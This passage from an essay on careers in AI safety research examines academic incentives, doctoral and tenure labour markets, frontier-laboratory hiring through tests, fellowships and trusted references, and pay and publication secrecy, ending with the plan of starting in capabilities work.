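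Established academics helped to make safety research respectable. Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist, founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. More recently, some of the pressure to work on safety has come from students. Saphra told Transformer that "academia is not hurting for students" who want to do so. She and Wiegreffe have written that the demand for supervisors has pushed some academics in natural language processing into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal algorithms. Some established academics have therefore followed the young, rather than the other way round as in the herding models, because professors find it hard to do much research without students.

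The same demand can make some kinds of safety research fashionable. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, warns that newcomers may favour the most visible laboratories and prevailing approaches over less publicised work that would do more good.

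Some advisers are still unconvinced of the value of safety work, especially when it involves human participants. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about what stops them from running studies with human participants. Some interviewees said that their mentors or institutions opposed such research or saw little value in it. One doctoral student described an adviser who only wanted to improve benchmark results and build human-level AI. The student planned to work on what seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. This is the reverse of relabelling ordinary research as safety work, and it suggests that safety and ethics can still be the less respectable label in some research groups.

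Another interviewee, who worked in a theoretical group, avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Her reluctance had more to do with sexism and the method's low standing than with opinions of safety.

Such cases do not appear to be typical. Bo and colleagues asked 93 people to rate barriers to human research on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Respondents rated the effect on their careers at 0.93, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. But they all already worked in safety or ethics, and most were recruited through a conference on the subject, so the survey would have missed anyone whose adviser had talked them out of the field.

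Some of the harshest criticism of safety research now comes from researchers in AI ethics. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and that no safety paper names Black communities. Part of the gap exists because they classify most work on social bias as ethics, but they also found that only three of 254 papers on race use safety terms to describe racial harm. They attribute the neglect to the safety movement's intellectual roots, which they connect to eugenics. They see the growth of safety research as a problem because it may determine how everyone evaluates AI.

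A researcher who takes up safety may gain standing at NeurIPS and lose it at FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The loss at FAccT is unlikely to affect most researchers' decisions, since 97% of safety papers appear at the machine learning and language conferences and only 63 in six years appeared at the three ethics conferences.

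## The academic labour market for machine learning researchers

Universities judge researchers largely by their published papers, so the growth of safety papers at the main conferences has made an academic career in safety more practical. But working in a niche can still be risky, because departments hire few of the people they train and an aspiring professor has to convince many people outside her own speciality.

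### From doctorate to tenure

A student who wants to become a professor in the United States first needs a place on a doctoral programme, and these places have become harder to get. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers North American departments that award doctorates in computing. Its chapter on *Doctoral Programs* follows 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. Applications to these departments rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, but the number of new computer science students fell by 15% in 2025.

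Doctoral students in machine learning try to publish at selective conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, which count for more in computer science than most journals. Reviewers normally read submissions without knowing who wrote them, so an unknown student can compete with a famous laboratory if the reviewers see why the student's question matters.

Academic hiring committees also read letters from a candidate's supervisor and other senior researchers. A committee learns little from "the best student I have taught in ten years" unless it knows how good the writer's other students were. The most useful letter is a calibrated reference, a recommendation from someone whose standards the employer knows and trusts.

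The committee also considers whether the candidate fits the department. Professors teach and supervise in particular subjects, and colleagues from other subjects have a say in hiring. A safety researcher may do better if she can also present herself as a specialist in an established area. Saphra, whom Transformer described as an incoming professor at Boston University, works on interpretability, which a department can count as natural language processing. Someone who works on agent foundations would find it harder to present her work as part of an established area.

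As an assistant professor, she needs grants to pay for students and computing power. American federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer, so she may depend on the same donors as the non-profits. A department that regards federal grants as the mark of a serious researcher might give her less credit for money from those donors.

A university usually decides after about six years whether to give a tenure-track professor a permanent post. It reviews her papers, grants and teaching, and asks senior academics elsewhere for their opinions. If a problem takes four years to produce a publishable result, she has little time for a second attempt. Many academics never reach this review. Higher Ed Dive reports that, across all subjects, 32% of American faculty held full-time tenured or tenure-track posts in 2023, compared with 53% in 1987.

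Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, complain that universities have come to rely on paper counts, citation totals and journal rankings. They want hiring and promotion to reward robust, replicated and substantial work instead. This change would probably help machine learning researchers who study neglected topics. If those topics attract fewer citations, as neglected genes do, a committee that counts citations will undervalue the people who study them.

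### Strangers and referees

Public papers greatly help researchers without connections, because a committee on another continent can read them and check the results. Companies and non-profits can read them too, so publishing is a fairly safe way for a student to build a reputation before deciding where she wants to work.

Some safety researchers don't publish at machine learning venues. In a 2023 passage quoted by Transformer, Krueger wrote that those outside universities gave him three reasons: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. These reasons make sense for people who expect to keep working with the same people, but anyone who later applies for a university job will have little to show a hiring committee that doesn't know them.

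A tenure case depends on referees' letters as well as papers, and referees can be hard to find in a niche with few senior researchers. Suppose a department wants letters from eight full professors who have never worked with the candidate. In a field with 200 full professors, it can easily find eight, even if she has written papers with 20 of them. In a niche with 15, of whom she has worked with eight, only seven remain. The department then has to ask people in neighbouring fields, who know less about her work and may judge it by their opinion of the niche.

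Growth in a niche solves this problem slowly. Many of the people who started publishing on safety in 2024 and 2025 are students, and few will be senior enough to assess a tenure case before the late 2030s. Some experienced safety researchers work at companies or non-profits, but a committee of professors may give their opinions less weight.

### More authors and fewer posts

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, examined how much of the growth in computer science papers came from more people publishing and how much from each person publishing more. They divided each paper equally among its authors, so that

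number of papers = number of authors × average papers per author

Between 2022 and 2025, the rising number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in computer science preprints. About 156,000 people posted them in 2021 and about 309,000 in 2025. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, grew 24-fold between 2017 and 2025, and the number of people submitting grew 25-fold.

Average output per researcher has been stable, but the gap between researchers has grown. Li and colleagues studied the 5% of authors with the most first-author papers between 2018 and 2020. Among those who also wrote first-author papers in both 2021 and 2025, average output rose by about a third, while the median stayed at two papers a year. A committee that raised its standards in line with this group's average would therefore expect more papers than a typical member of the group writes.

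Many newcomers soon stop publishing. Li and colleagues followed about 174,000 people who published their first computer science paper between 2010 and 2022:

| Authors of the first paper | Newcomers | Published again within three years | Published in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included someone with earlier computer science papers | 158,870 | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| All newcomers | 15,331 | 51.5% | 27.7% |

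An experienced co-author may help a newcomer keep publishing, for example by suggesting the next project. But newcomers with such co-authors are also more likely to be doctoral students who need further papers, while a team of newcomers may have written up a class project. People who stop publishing have not necessarily left research, since some will have joined companies that keep their work private. If experienced co-authors do help, a student in a niche area could get some of the benefit by writing with an established researcher from a neighbouring area.

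The number of academic posts has not kept up with the number of graduates. In the departments that the Computing Research Association's survey follows over time, computer science doctorates rose by 50.6% between 2020 and 2025. The number of assistant professors rose by only 20.2%, according to the survey's chapter on *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, and fell by 6.6% in 2025. Departments plan to recruit assistant professors at a rate of about 11.5% in the coming year.

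Even a full recovery would leave most graduates without a professorship. The Computing Research Association reports that the median programme awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor. At that rate, a professor trains 13 or 14 people over a 30-year career, and only one of them can become a professor unless the number of posts grows. The others need a reputation that employers outside universities will recognise.

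### Where doctoral graduates go

Most of those employers are companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of data on AI from an institute at Stanford University, counts the first jobs of people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada. The 2010 figures show how much has changed:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share of the three |
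|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Industry's share for 2024 is 63% if the total includes people who were unemployed, self-employed or in other work. The share fell recently because the number of graduates going into academia nearly doubled, while companies hired about the same number each year. Stanford HAI argues that this fall challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. However, the academic total does not separate tenure-track posts from temporary ones, so some of these graduates may only have postponed the choice between academia and industry.

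Newer figures for computing as a whole suggest that the shift may already have ended. In the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, industry's share of new doctorates with known jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. Both sets of figures come from the Taulbee Survey, so they are not independent evidence, and AI graduates may not have followed the overall pattern in 2025.

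The survey also has gaps. At all the American departments that responded in 2025, 935 of the 1,515 graduates with known jobs (61.7%) went to industry and 488 (32.2%) to academia. But departments did not know what another 578 graduates were doing, so industry's true share could be anywhere from 45% to 72%. Some departments do not respond, and the average response rate among American institutions has been 73%, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

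The number of AI doctorates also depends on the definition used. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports 4,854 AI-relevant doctorates in mathematics and computer science in the United States in 2022, more than ten times the number in the AI Index chart for that year.

### Which academics leave for companies

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that 4,751 of 60,701 AI researchers (8%) had moved from a university or other non-commercial employer to a company. The study traced careers through the employers that authors listed on 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. It included only researchers whose papers spanned at least five years and who had published since 2015.

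To see who was most likely to move, they used a survival analysis, a method for studying how long it takes for something to happen. Their version, the Cox model, starts with a baseline chance that someone who has not yet moved will do so in a given year, then multiplies it according to her characteristics:

chance of moving = baseline × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic and each β measures how much it matters. A coefficient of 0.568, for example, multiplies the chance by e^0.568, or 1.76. The main results convert as follows:

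| Characteristic | Effect on the chance of moving that year |
|---|---|
| Published on deep learning, with basic controls | 76% higher |
| Published on deep learning, with all controls | 19% higher |
| Ten times as many citations in total | 143% higher |
| Top instead of bottom for citations that year | 78% higher |
| One more paper that year | 5% lower |

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was the speciality that companies wanted most. The coefficient for deep learning falls by about two-thirds once the model accounts for citations, number of papers and position in the network of co-authors. This suggests companies hired deep learning specialists largely because they were highly cited. But choosing a fashionable topic can bring citations, so the 19% may understate how much the choice of topic matters.

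These results fit the idea that public papers allow strangers to spot talent. With all the controls included, people who had collaborated more with company researchers were slightly less likely to move, which counts against personal connections as the main route. But that finding is fragile, because the association was reversed in a simpler version of the model.

Jurowetzki and colleagues also conclude that moves happen early in careers. The direction is plausible, but the coefficient for seniority is −13.4, which, taken literally, means that one more year of experience makes a move almost impossible. The method also misses anyone who stopped publishing when they joined a company.

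Most experimental safety research now uses deep learning, as capabilities work does. If the result applies to safety research, which is an interpretation, a university researcher who runs experiments on language models should attract companies more than a theorist does, whether she works on capabilities or safety.

Jurowetzki and colleagues then matched researchers who had moved from universities to companies with similar researchers who had stayed. After moving, they rose about 8 percentile points in the annual citation ranking relative to those who stayed, then lost about 0.7 points a year, so the advantage disappeared after about a decade. Jurowetzki and colleagues also found a smaller flow from companies back to universities and suggest that some people may not have enjoyed industry. They did not study the people who returned separately, so they cannot say what made returning possible.

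### Pay and the freedom to publish

Companies pay more than universities, but economists have long argued that scientists will accept less money to be able to publish. This trade can be hard to see in salary data because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern (2004) avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* by comparing different job offers made to the same biologists. He found that employers who let researchers take part in open science offered lower pay.

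In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach asked doctoral students how much extra pay they would want to take a company job that did not let them publish. The answers varied widely, and some students would have given up publishing for little or no extra pay. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one graduate will choose.

For much of the 2010s, machine learning researchers could earn high salaries at large technology companies and still publish. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that companies allowed this partly to attract talent. Since about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have restricted what their staff can publish, according to Transformer. The citation gains in the 2000–2020 data may therefore be larger than someone joining a company today should expect.

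Publishing makes it easier to change jobs, so it has value even for researchers who do not enjoy it. After five years of confidential work, a researcher may be excellent and well known to her colleagues, but a university will have little recent work to assess. Moving from a university to a company is therefore easier than moving back, unless the company lets her publish.

### What universities offer safety researchers

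Some universities now have centres dedicated to safety work, such as Russell's at Berkeley. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving makes grants for work on advanced AI to universities and individual researchers as well as non-profits. Doctoral places are probably the tighter constraint, because student demand for supervisors has drawn in academics from other specialities.

Governments are also building shared computing facilities. Chesterman and Loy point to a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in the United States, Isambard-AI in Britain and the LUMI supercomputer in Europe. Safety researchers have to share all of these with other users. Public funding is small compared with company spending. In 2021, the American government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

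The best argument for staying at a university is independence. In December 2020, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team there, after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. Jurowetzki and colleagues cite the case as a warning that companies may discourage research that conflicts with their commercial interests. A tenured professor can publish such a paper without asking her employer, but an assistant professor has less protection because she still needs her senior colleagues' votes for tenure.

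Chesterman and Loy argue that universities cannot compete with companies in building the most advanced systems and should specialise in evaluating those systems instead. They add that corporate safety research favours alignment and pre-release testing over problems that appear after release, such as bias. A researcher who considers alignment the most urgent problem might see that emphasis as a reason to join a company.

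Academics also need access to AI models and their training data to judge them independently. Companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and many of them release neither. Academics who use a model through a company's website can lose access at any time, and even when a company publishes a model, they often cannot find out what data it was trained on. Chesterman and Loy acknowledge that these limits make claims about such systems hard to verify, which weakens their proposal unless companies or governments provide better access.

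How much researchers need access to a company's own models depends on the topic. A doctoral student studying how language models represent facts can run most of her experiments on models that anyone can download, but one studying how a company's newest model changed during training will probably need to work there, or with someone who does.

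## How frontier laboratories hire researchers

Frontier laboratories do not officially require a doctorate or published papers, and a professor's letter may not help an applicant much. They test candidates, give some of them temporary jobs to see how they work, and ask people they trust for their opinion of candidates. The tests give applicants without connections a real chance at an engineering job, but in safety research the opinions of a few well-placed mentors seem to matter more.

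### Degrees and first impressions

OpenAI calls itself "not credential-driven" in its *Interview guide*. It wants both established experts and people with "high potential", meaning those who have learned a new subject quickly and produced results in it. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning, and about half have doctorates. Anthropic suggests that applicants put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumés.

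Both companies are trying to attract applicants, and Anthropic's figures don't show whether a doctorate helps, because that depends on how many applicants have one. If half do, they succeed as often as the others, but if only a fifth do, they succeed four times as often. The technical staff also includes many engineers, so the proportion with doctorates may be higher among researchers. Anthropic doesn't separate the two jobs sharply, though. It advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in those interviews, and engineers are often first authors on its papers.

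In OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025), a recorded event for applicants, Sarah Warkov said she was reviewing more than 1,000 applicants a month for the company's robotics group. Even if she did nothing else, she would have less than ten minutes for each. She wants evidence that someone has carried a project from start to finish, preferably with figures for the result, and rarely looks for a single credential. She also seeks out people who may never have thought of applying, such as winners of Rubik's Cube competitions.

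Warkov added that OpenAI wants people to be concerned about the safety of what it is building. According to *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a guide from the interview-practice company interviewing.io, Anthropic's recruiters test candidates' commitment to the company's mission in the first call, and interviewers return to it later. A student might hide her worries about AI from a sceptical adviser, but they could help her in these interviews if she also thinks the company should exist.

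### Tests and interviews

OpenAI's guide describes the usual process:

- The recruiting team reviews the résumé, which typically takes a week.
- A recruiter or the hiring manager talks to the candidate about her work and motives.
- The candidate takes one or more skills tests, such as a take-home project or a session of coding with an interviewer.
- Four to six people interview her for a total of four to six hours, over one or two days.
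- OpenAI decides within a week, and the recruiter may ask for references.

OpenAI's interview process takes between two weeks and two months, according to *OpenAI interview process*, a guide by the interview coaching company IGotAnOffer. Google DeepMind interviews candidates in four stages and asks them to sign an agreement so that its staff can share information with them more freely.

Harvard FAS Career Services' *How to Get and Ace Interviews at OpenAI* (2025) warns that the company's interviews focus more on coding than on research, and that the coding questions are very hard software engineering problems rather than machine learning ones. A good researcher can therefore fail these interviews, since someone who has spent five years on alignment theory, for example, would be tested on skills that her papers don't demonstrate.

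Applicants referred by an employee might skip the coding challenge, according to Interviewing.io's guide, which draws on conversations with Anthropic engineers in 2026. The guide is commercial and covers software engineers, so it is weak evidence about researchers. But it would make sense for a company to test strangers more than people its own staff can describe.

The best-documented hiring test shows how far a candidate can get without a reputation. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes the take-home test he built for Anthropic's performance engineers, who do mostly capabilities work, making models train and run faster on the company's chips. Candidates had four hours to make a program for a simulated chip run as fast as possible. Hume avoided deep learning because most performance engineers had not worked on it and could learn what they needed on the job.

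More than 1,000 people have completed the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, and Anthropic was confident enough to hire them because of their test results. In Holmström's model, an employer learns about a worker's ability from one noisy result a year. A good test measures ability much more precisely in an afternoon, so a long record matters less.

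AI has been making take-home tests harder to design. Anthropic normally tells applicants to do them without AI (*How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*), but Hume allowed it because engineers use it at work. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate's four-hour result. Hume wrote a harder version with a two-hour limit, which worked for several months until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score.

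Hume's third version of the test uses puzzles in a tiny, peculiar programming language. It resembles the job less, but Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it, and in early results, candidates with stronger past work have scored higher. Hume wonders how long the test will last. If tests like this stopped separating good candidates from weak ones, laboratories would have to rely more on past work and recommendations, which people unknown to the laboratories are the least likely to have.

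### Fellowships and residencies as trials

Laboratories also hire people for a few months and watch them work. These are the main programmes, with MATS for comparison:

| Programme | Length | Pay | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | $18,300 a month (2026) | Most residents who perform well get an offer |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week (early 2026), or about $16,700 a month | Over 35% have joined Anthropic |
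| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | First fellows finish in February 2027 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | Not tied to one employer |

OpenAI started the Residency in April 2022 for researchers and engineers who were not working on AI. It replaced earlier programmes that taught a curriculum. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that the Residency takes about 30 people a year from fields such as physics and neuroscience. One former resident was a professional classical pianist. OpenAI does not require a degree, but it holds residents to the same standard in mathematics and programming as full-time staff.

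According to Lazarus, nearly every resident who performs well receives an offer, and everyone who had received one by July 2025 had accepted. This doesn't show what share of all residents OpenAI hires, because the company decides who has performed well and doesn't report how many do. The advertisement for 2026, which Opportunity Desk (2025) reproduced, says only that "some" residents may be considered for full-time roles, depending on their performance and business needs.

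Anthropic publishes hiring and publication rates for its fellowship programme. The programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. In a posting with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic reported that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts had received a full-time offer and over 80% had produced papers. In its latest announcement, for the cohort starting in January 2027, it reports that over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full-time on safety and over 65% have published work from the fellowship.

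One employment figure counts offers and the other counts fellows who joined. If 40% of fellows receive offers and seven in eight of those accept, 35% join. The share who join may also have fallen as the programme grew, and the most recent fellows have had little time to publish or start a job. If 35% of 200 fellows joined, about 70 people would have entered Anthropic's safety work through the programme.

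None of this shows how much the fellowship itself improves anyone's chances of being hired. Anthropic looks for applicants who would want a full-time job there, and it interviews and tests them before they start, so some of them could probably have got a job anyway. The fellowship doesn't require a doctorate, papers or experience in machine learning, but selection for the 2026 cohorts began with a reference check, so applicants were expected to know someone who would vouch for them.

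Fellows mostly use models that are open to outsiders, which makes it easier to publish what they find. A successful fellow leaves with a public paper and a mentor who has watched her work for four months. Anthropic encouraged applicants to its pilot by noting that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators.

Mentors at Anthropic pitch projects, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it. A fellow who hopes for a job therefore has a reason to follow her mentor's agenda even if she privately doubts it, as in the herding models.

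The programme is also no longer only for safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists separate tracks for January 2027, including AI safety, AI security, reinforcement learning, and machine learning systems and performance. The last is close to the work of Hume's team. An applicant with the right skills can therefore choose between safety and capabilities work on the application form without giving up a place at a prestigious company.

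### Why a trusted reference counts for so much

In the most detailed study of how safety teams choose people, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at laboratories, non-profits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies, so the findings are not only about frontier laboratories. Employers relied most on whether a candidate had worked directly with them or with someone whose standards they trusted. They found this more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications.

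Ordinary academic letters had little value, since, in the words of the report, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some invented numbers show why. Half of all applicants are able. A generous professor praises 95% of the able ones and 90% of the others, while a strict mentor gives her top rating to 60% of the able ones and 10% of the others. The probability that an applicant is able then becomes

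- after the professor's praise: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51
- after the mentor's top rating: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 0.86
- without the mentor's top rating: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) = 0.31

The professor's letter barely changes the employer's opinion. The mentor's letter is a useful, calibrated reference because she often withholds her highest praise.

How sure an employer needs to be depends on what a mistake costs. If a good hire is worth G and a bad one costs L, hiring pays when the probability q that the applicant is able satisfies

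q > L / (G + L)

When the loss from a bad hire (L) equals the gain from a good one (G), an employer should take anyone who is more likely than not to be able. Some of MATS's interviewees had money for staff but not enough senior people to supervise them. A bad hire takes up the time of a supervisor whom the team cannot replace. If that makes L three times as large as G, the threshold rises to 0.75, which the mentor's applicant passes and the professor's does not. A shortage of supervisors makes employers very selective and dependent on the few referees whose recommendations can raise an applicant above the threshold.

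Supervision was not the only obstacle. Some larger organisations had room for more people but could not get internal approval for the posts.

The interviewees disagreed about how long a trial should last. Some found three-month fellowships too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Employers also wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as speed, independence and research taste (the ability to pick promising questions). This would help fellows whose mentors are less well known. But if mentors knew that fellows' jobs depended on the evaluations, they could inflate their ratings, as professors do in recommendation letters.

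MATS has an interest in this finding, because it runs a fellowship that mainly provides close observation and references from known mentors, and its report ends with a request for donations. MATS describes the work as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study, and does not report how many interviewees held each view. The main finding is still believable, because Anthropic's remark about outside collaborators and Altair's preference for people he already knew both support it. Hume's test is the clearest counterexample, but it measures a skill that a computer can score in clock cycles, and nobody has an equally quick test of research taste.

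### Safety research and safety in products

Frontier laboratories have two kinds of safety job, and they fill them differently. Researchers explore new methods and test them in experiments. Other staff build those methods into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS's interviewees thought people could not learn this second job outside a frontier laboratory. It requires senior engineering skills that usually come from years in industry.

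Laboratories therefore tend to fill these product posts from their own engineering staff, who already know the company's systems. Fellows and other outsiders have a better chance of getting a research post, especially if they have a speciality such as evaluating language models. Warkov says that moving between teams at OpenAI is fairly seamless and that hiring managers love internal transfers. An engineer who has worked on a company's chatbot for three years may be better placed to join its product safeguards team than a safety researcher with several good papers. There is also almost no public record of such moves.

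A job on a safety team lasts only as long as the company wants the team. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship for external researchers in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. Funding for outside researchers helps newcomers but does not replace permanent jobs.

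### Known to colleagues, unknown to outsiders

Once a researcher joins a laboratory, the company reviews her papers, which changes who can judge her work. Transformer reports that the restrictions since 2022 also cover what staff post online, and that communications teams worry about helping competitors as well as alarming the public. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalls that the company still had room then for research without a commercial use. He suspects that keeping such work separate from the company's products would be harder now.

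A university researcher's colleagues and the rest of her field know her work mostly through the same papers. In a frontier laboratory, a researcher's colleagues also see her code, her unpublished experiments and the projects she advised against, while outsiders see her job title and perhaps her name in a long list of authors. An employer who cannot tell a laboratory's staff apart has to treat them all as average. If colleagues put one researcher's chance of being capable at 0.9 and another's at 0.5, an outsider who knows only where they work would put both at 0.7, so secrecy helps the weaker researcher at the stronger one's expense.

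The stronger researcher can recover some of that loss if former colleagues have moved to other companies and can tell a new employer what she did. She would then find it easiest to move to companies where people from her old team already work. This probably limits capabilities researchers to a few employers more than it limits safety researchers, whose papers laboratories are more willing to release. But a safety researcher whose findings embarrassed the company would be affected as much as anyone.

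The most prominent researchers are known outside their laboratories despite the secrecy. Lazarus relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drew up a list of OpenAI staff and offered some of them signing bonuses of more than $100 million. Rival companies can evidently identify the people they want. Estimates suggest that about 2,000 people worldwide can advance large language models, and in a group that small, people hear about one another. The researchers most likely to have trouble changing employers are those whose teams value them highly but who are unknown elsewhere.

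A large study of job changes partly tests whether laboratories hire from a closed circle. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs by keywords in job titles and descriptions, and counted moves by people leaving those jobs.

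AI hiring became more concentrated. Across the United States, Europe and South-East Asia, the top tenth of companies received 55.8% of AI workers' moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022, approaching the share for other jobs, which stayed near 83%. In the United States, a company that had attracted twice as many AI workers as another could expect slightly more than twice as many new ones (about 2.06 times), compared with about 1.95 times for other jobs.

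Yet the leading companies changed often. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which ranks a company higher if people join it from other highly ranked companies, and treated the top tenth as the core. In an average year, 72.6% of companies in the American AI core stayed there, compared with 90.5% in the core for other jobs. New companies also entered more often. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since job moves in AI are much rarer than other job moves and a few extra hires can change a company's rank.

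These results count against the idea that a fixed group of companies controls all AI careers, but they are weak evidence about frontier researchers. The ten most central American companies included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, and many of the AI jobs therefore did not involve building the most capable models. The study leaves out moves to universities, and its data end in 2022, when the restrictions on publishing were only beginning. It also tracks companies' positions rather than whether individual researchers can leave. For frontier laboratories, the case for a small circle rests on how references and secrecy work, and nobody has measured this directly.

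### Pay for safety and capabilities work

At entry level, laboratories pay safety newcomers nearly as much as other newcomers. Anthropic's fellows received about 9% less per month than OpenAI pays its 2026 residents, who work with its research teams and count as full employees. This comparison is between two different companies, and both positions are temporary. The gap between laboratories and outside programs is much larger. MATS pays a $5,000 monthly stipend, less than a third of what Anthropic's fellows receive, although it also covers housing, meals and travel.

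The largest sums go to people who build more capable systems. Lazarus reports that Meta's packages for elite researchers could exceed $300 million over four years, more than 300 times a resident's annual rate. Meta was recruiting for a team devoted to "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. These figures were reported in the summer of 2025 for a handful of researchers, and some came from a rival with an interest in how Meta looked. They don't indicate ordinary salaries in either capabilities or safety work.

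Safety researchers may benefit indirectly from the competition for capabilities researchers. Many of them could do capabilities work, so laboratories have to pay them enough to keep them. A researcher who cares mainly about money still has reason to choose capabilities work if she thinks she might become a star. For an average newcomer, getting hired by a frontier laboratory at all affects her pay much more than whether she works on capabilities or safety.

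### Whether AI is reducing junior openings

MATS's interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, with AI agents now writing entire features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they noticed badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and others later had to rewrite.

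The same could happen in research. Most technical teams currently want people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda, which is a natural first job. But most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine experiments, and few people can create a new line of research in their first year.

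Hume's experience supports part of this argument. Performance engineers at Anthropic still have plenty to do, but more of it is difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that they work correctly. These tasks reward experience and are hard to test in two hours. But his team hired people straight from undergraduate study while models were improving quickly, and he says it still needs more strong engineers.

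Employers' forecasts are weaker evidence than a count of junior jobs over several years, but neither Hume nor MATS provides such a count. When a reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had come true, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. The number of temporary places for newcomers has clearly grown, judging by the expansion of Anthropic's fellowship. Fellowships may be replacing some permanent junior jobs. If so, newcomers would bear more of the risk, and a mentor's opinion after a few months would decide more careers.

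### Laboratories and universities compared

| | Frontier laboratory | University |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | Tests and interviews for engineers; earlier collaboration for safety researchers | Published papers |
| Best referee | A mentor or colleague whose standards the team knows | A supervisor for the first post; senior professors elsewhere for tenure |
| Speed | Two weeks to two months at OpenAI, or four to six months through a fellowship or residency | Several years for a doctorate, then about six more to a tenure decision |
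| Pay for newcomers | About $16,700 to $18,300 a month in fellowships and residencies | A doctoral stipend of about a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary |
| Publication | The company reviews papers and can hold them back | The researcher decides |
| Job security | No guarantee after a fellowship, and companies can close teams | Permanent after tenure, which few doctoral graduates reach |
| Cost of leaving | Low if former colleagues can vouch for her elsewhere; high if she needs recent papers for a university post | Low for a move to a company, which can read her papers; high if she gives up a tenure-track post and later wants another |

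## The plan to build a reputation in capabilities work first

Advisers have long told young people who worry about AI risk to take a capabilities job, gain skill and standing there, and move to safety work later. A researcher who follows this plan builds her reputation in a job she may consider less useful than safety work, or even harmful. The plan works only if she later moves to safety work and enough time remains for the move to matter.

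The general idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. *The career and the community* (2019), a post for people already in the movement, argued that most of them should spend their first few years building "career capital" rather than doing good directly, though it acknowledged that many of its claims were unsubstantiated. Career capital covers skills and character as well as credentials and connections, so it is broader than reputation.

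### The case for starting in capabilities

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* prints their answers in full. The replies are at least three years old. 80,000 Hours chose people with a range of views, so the number on each side is weak evidence of how common each opinion is.

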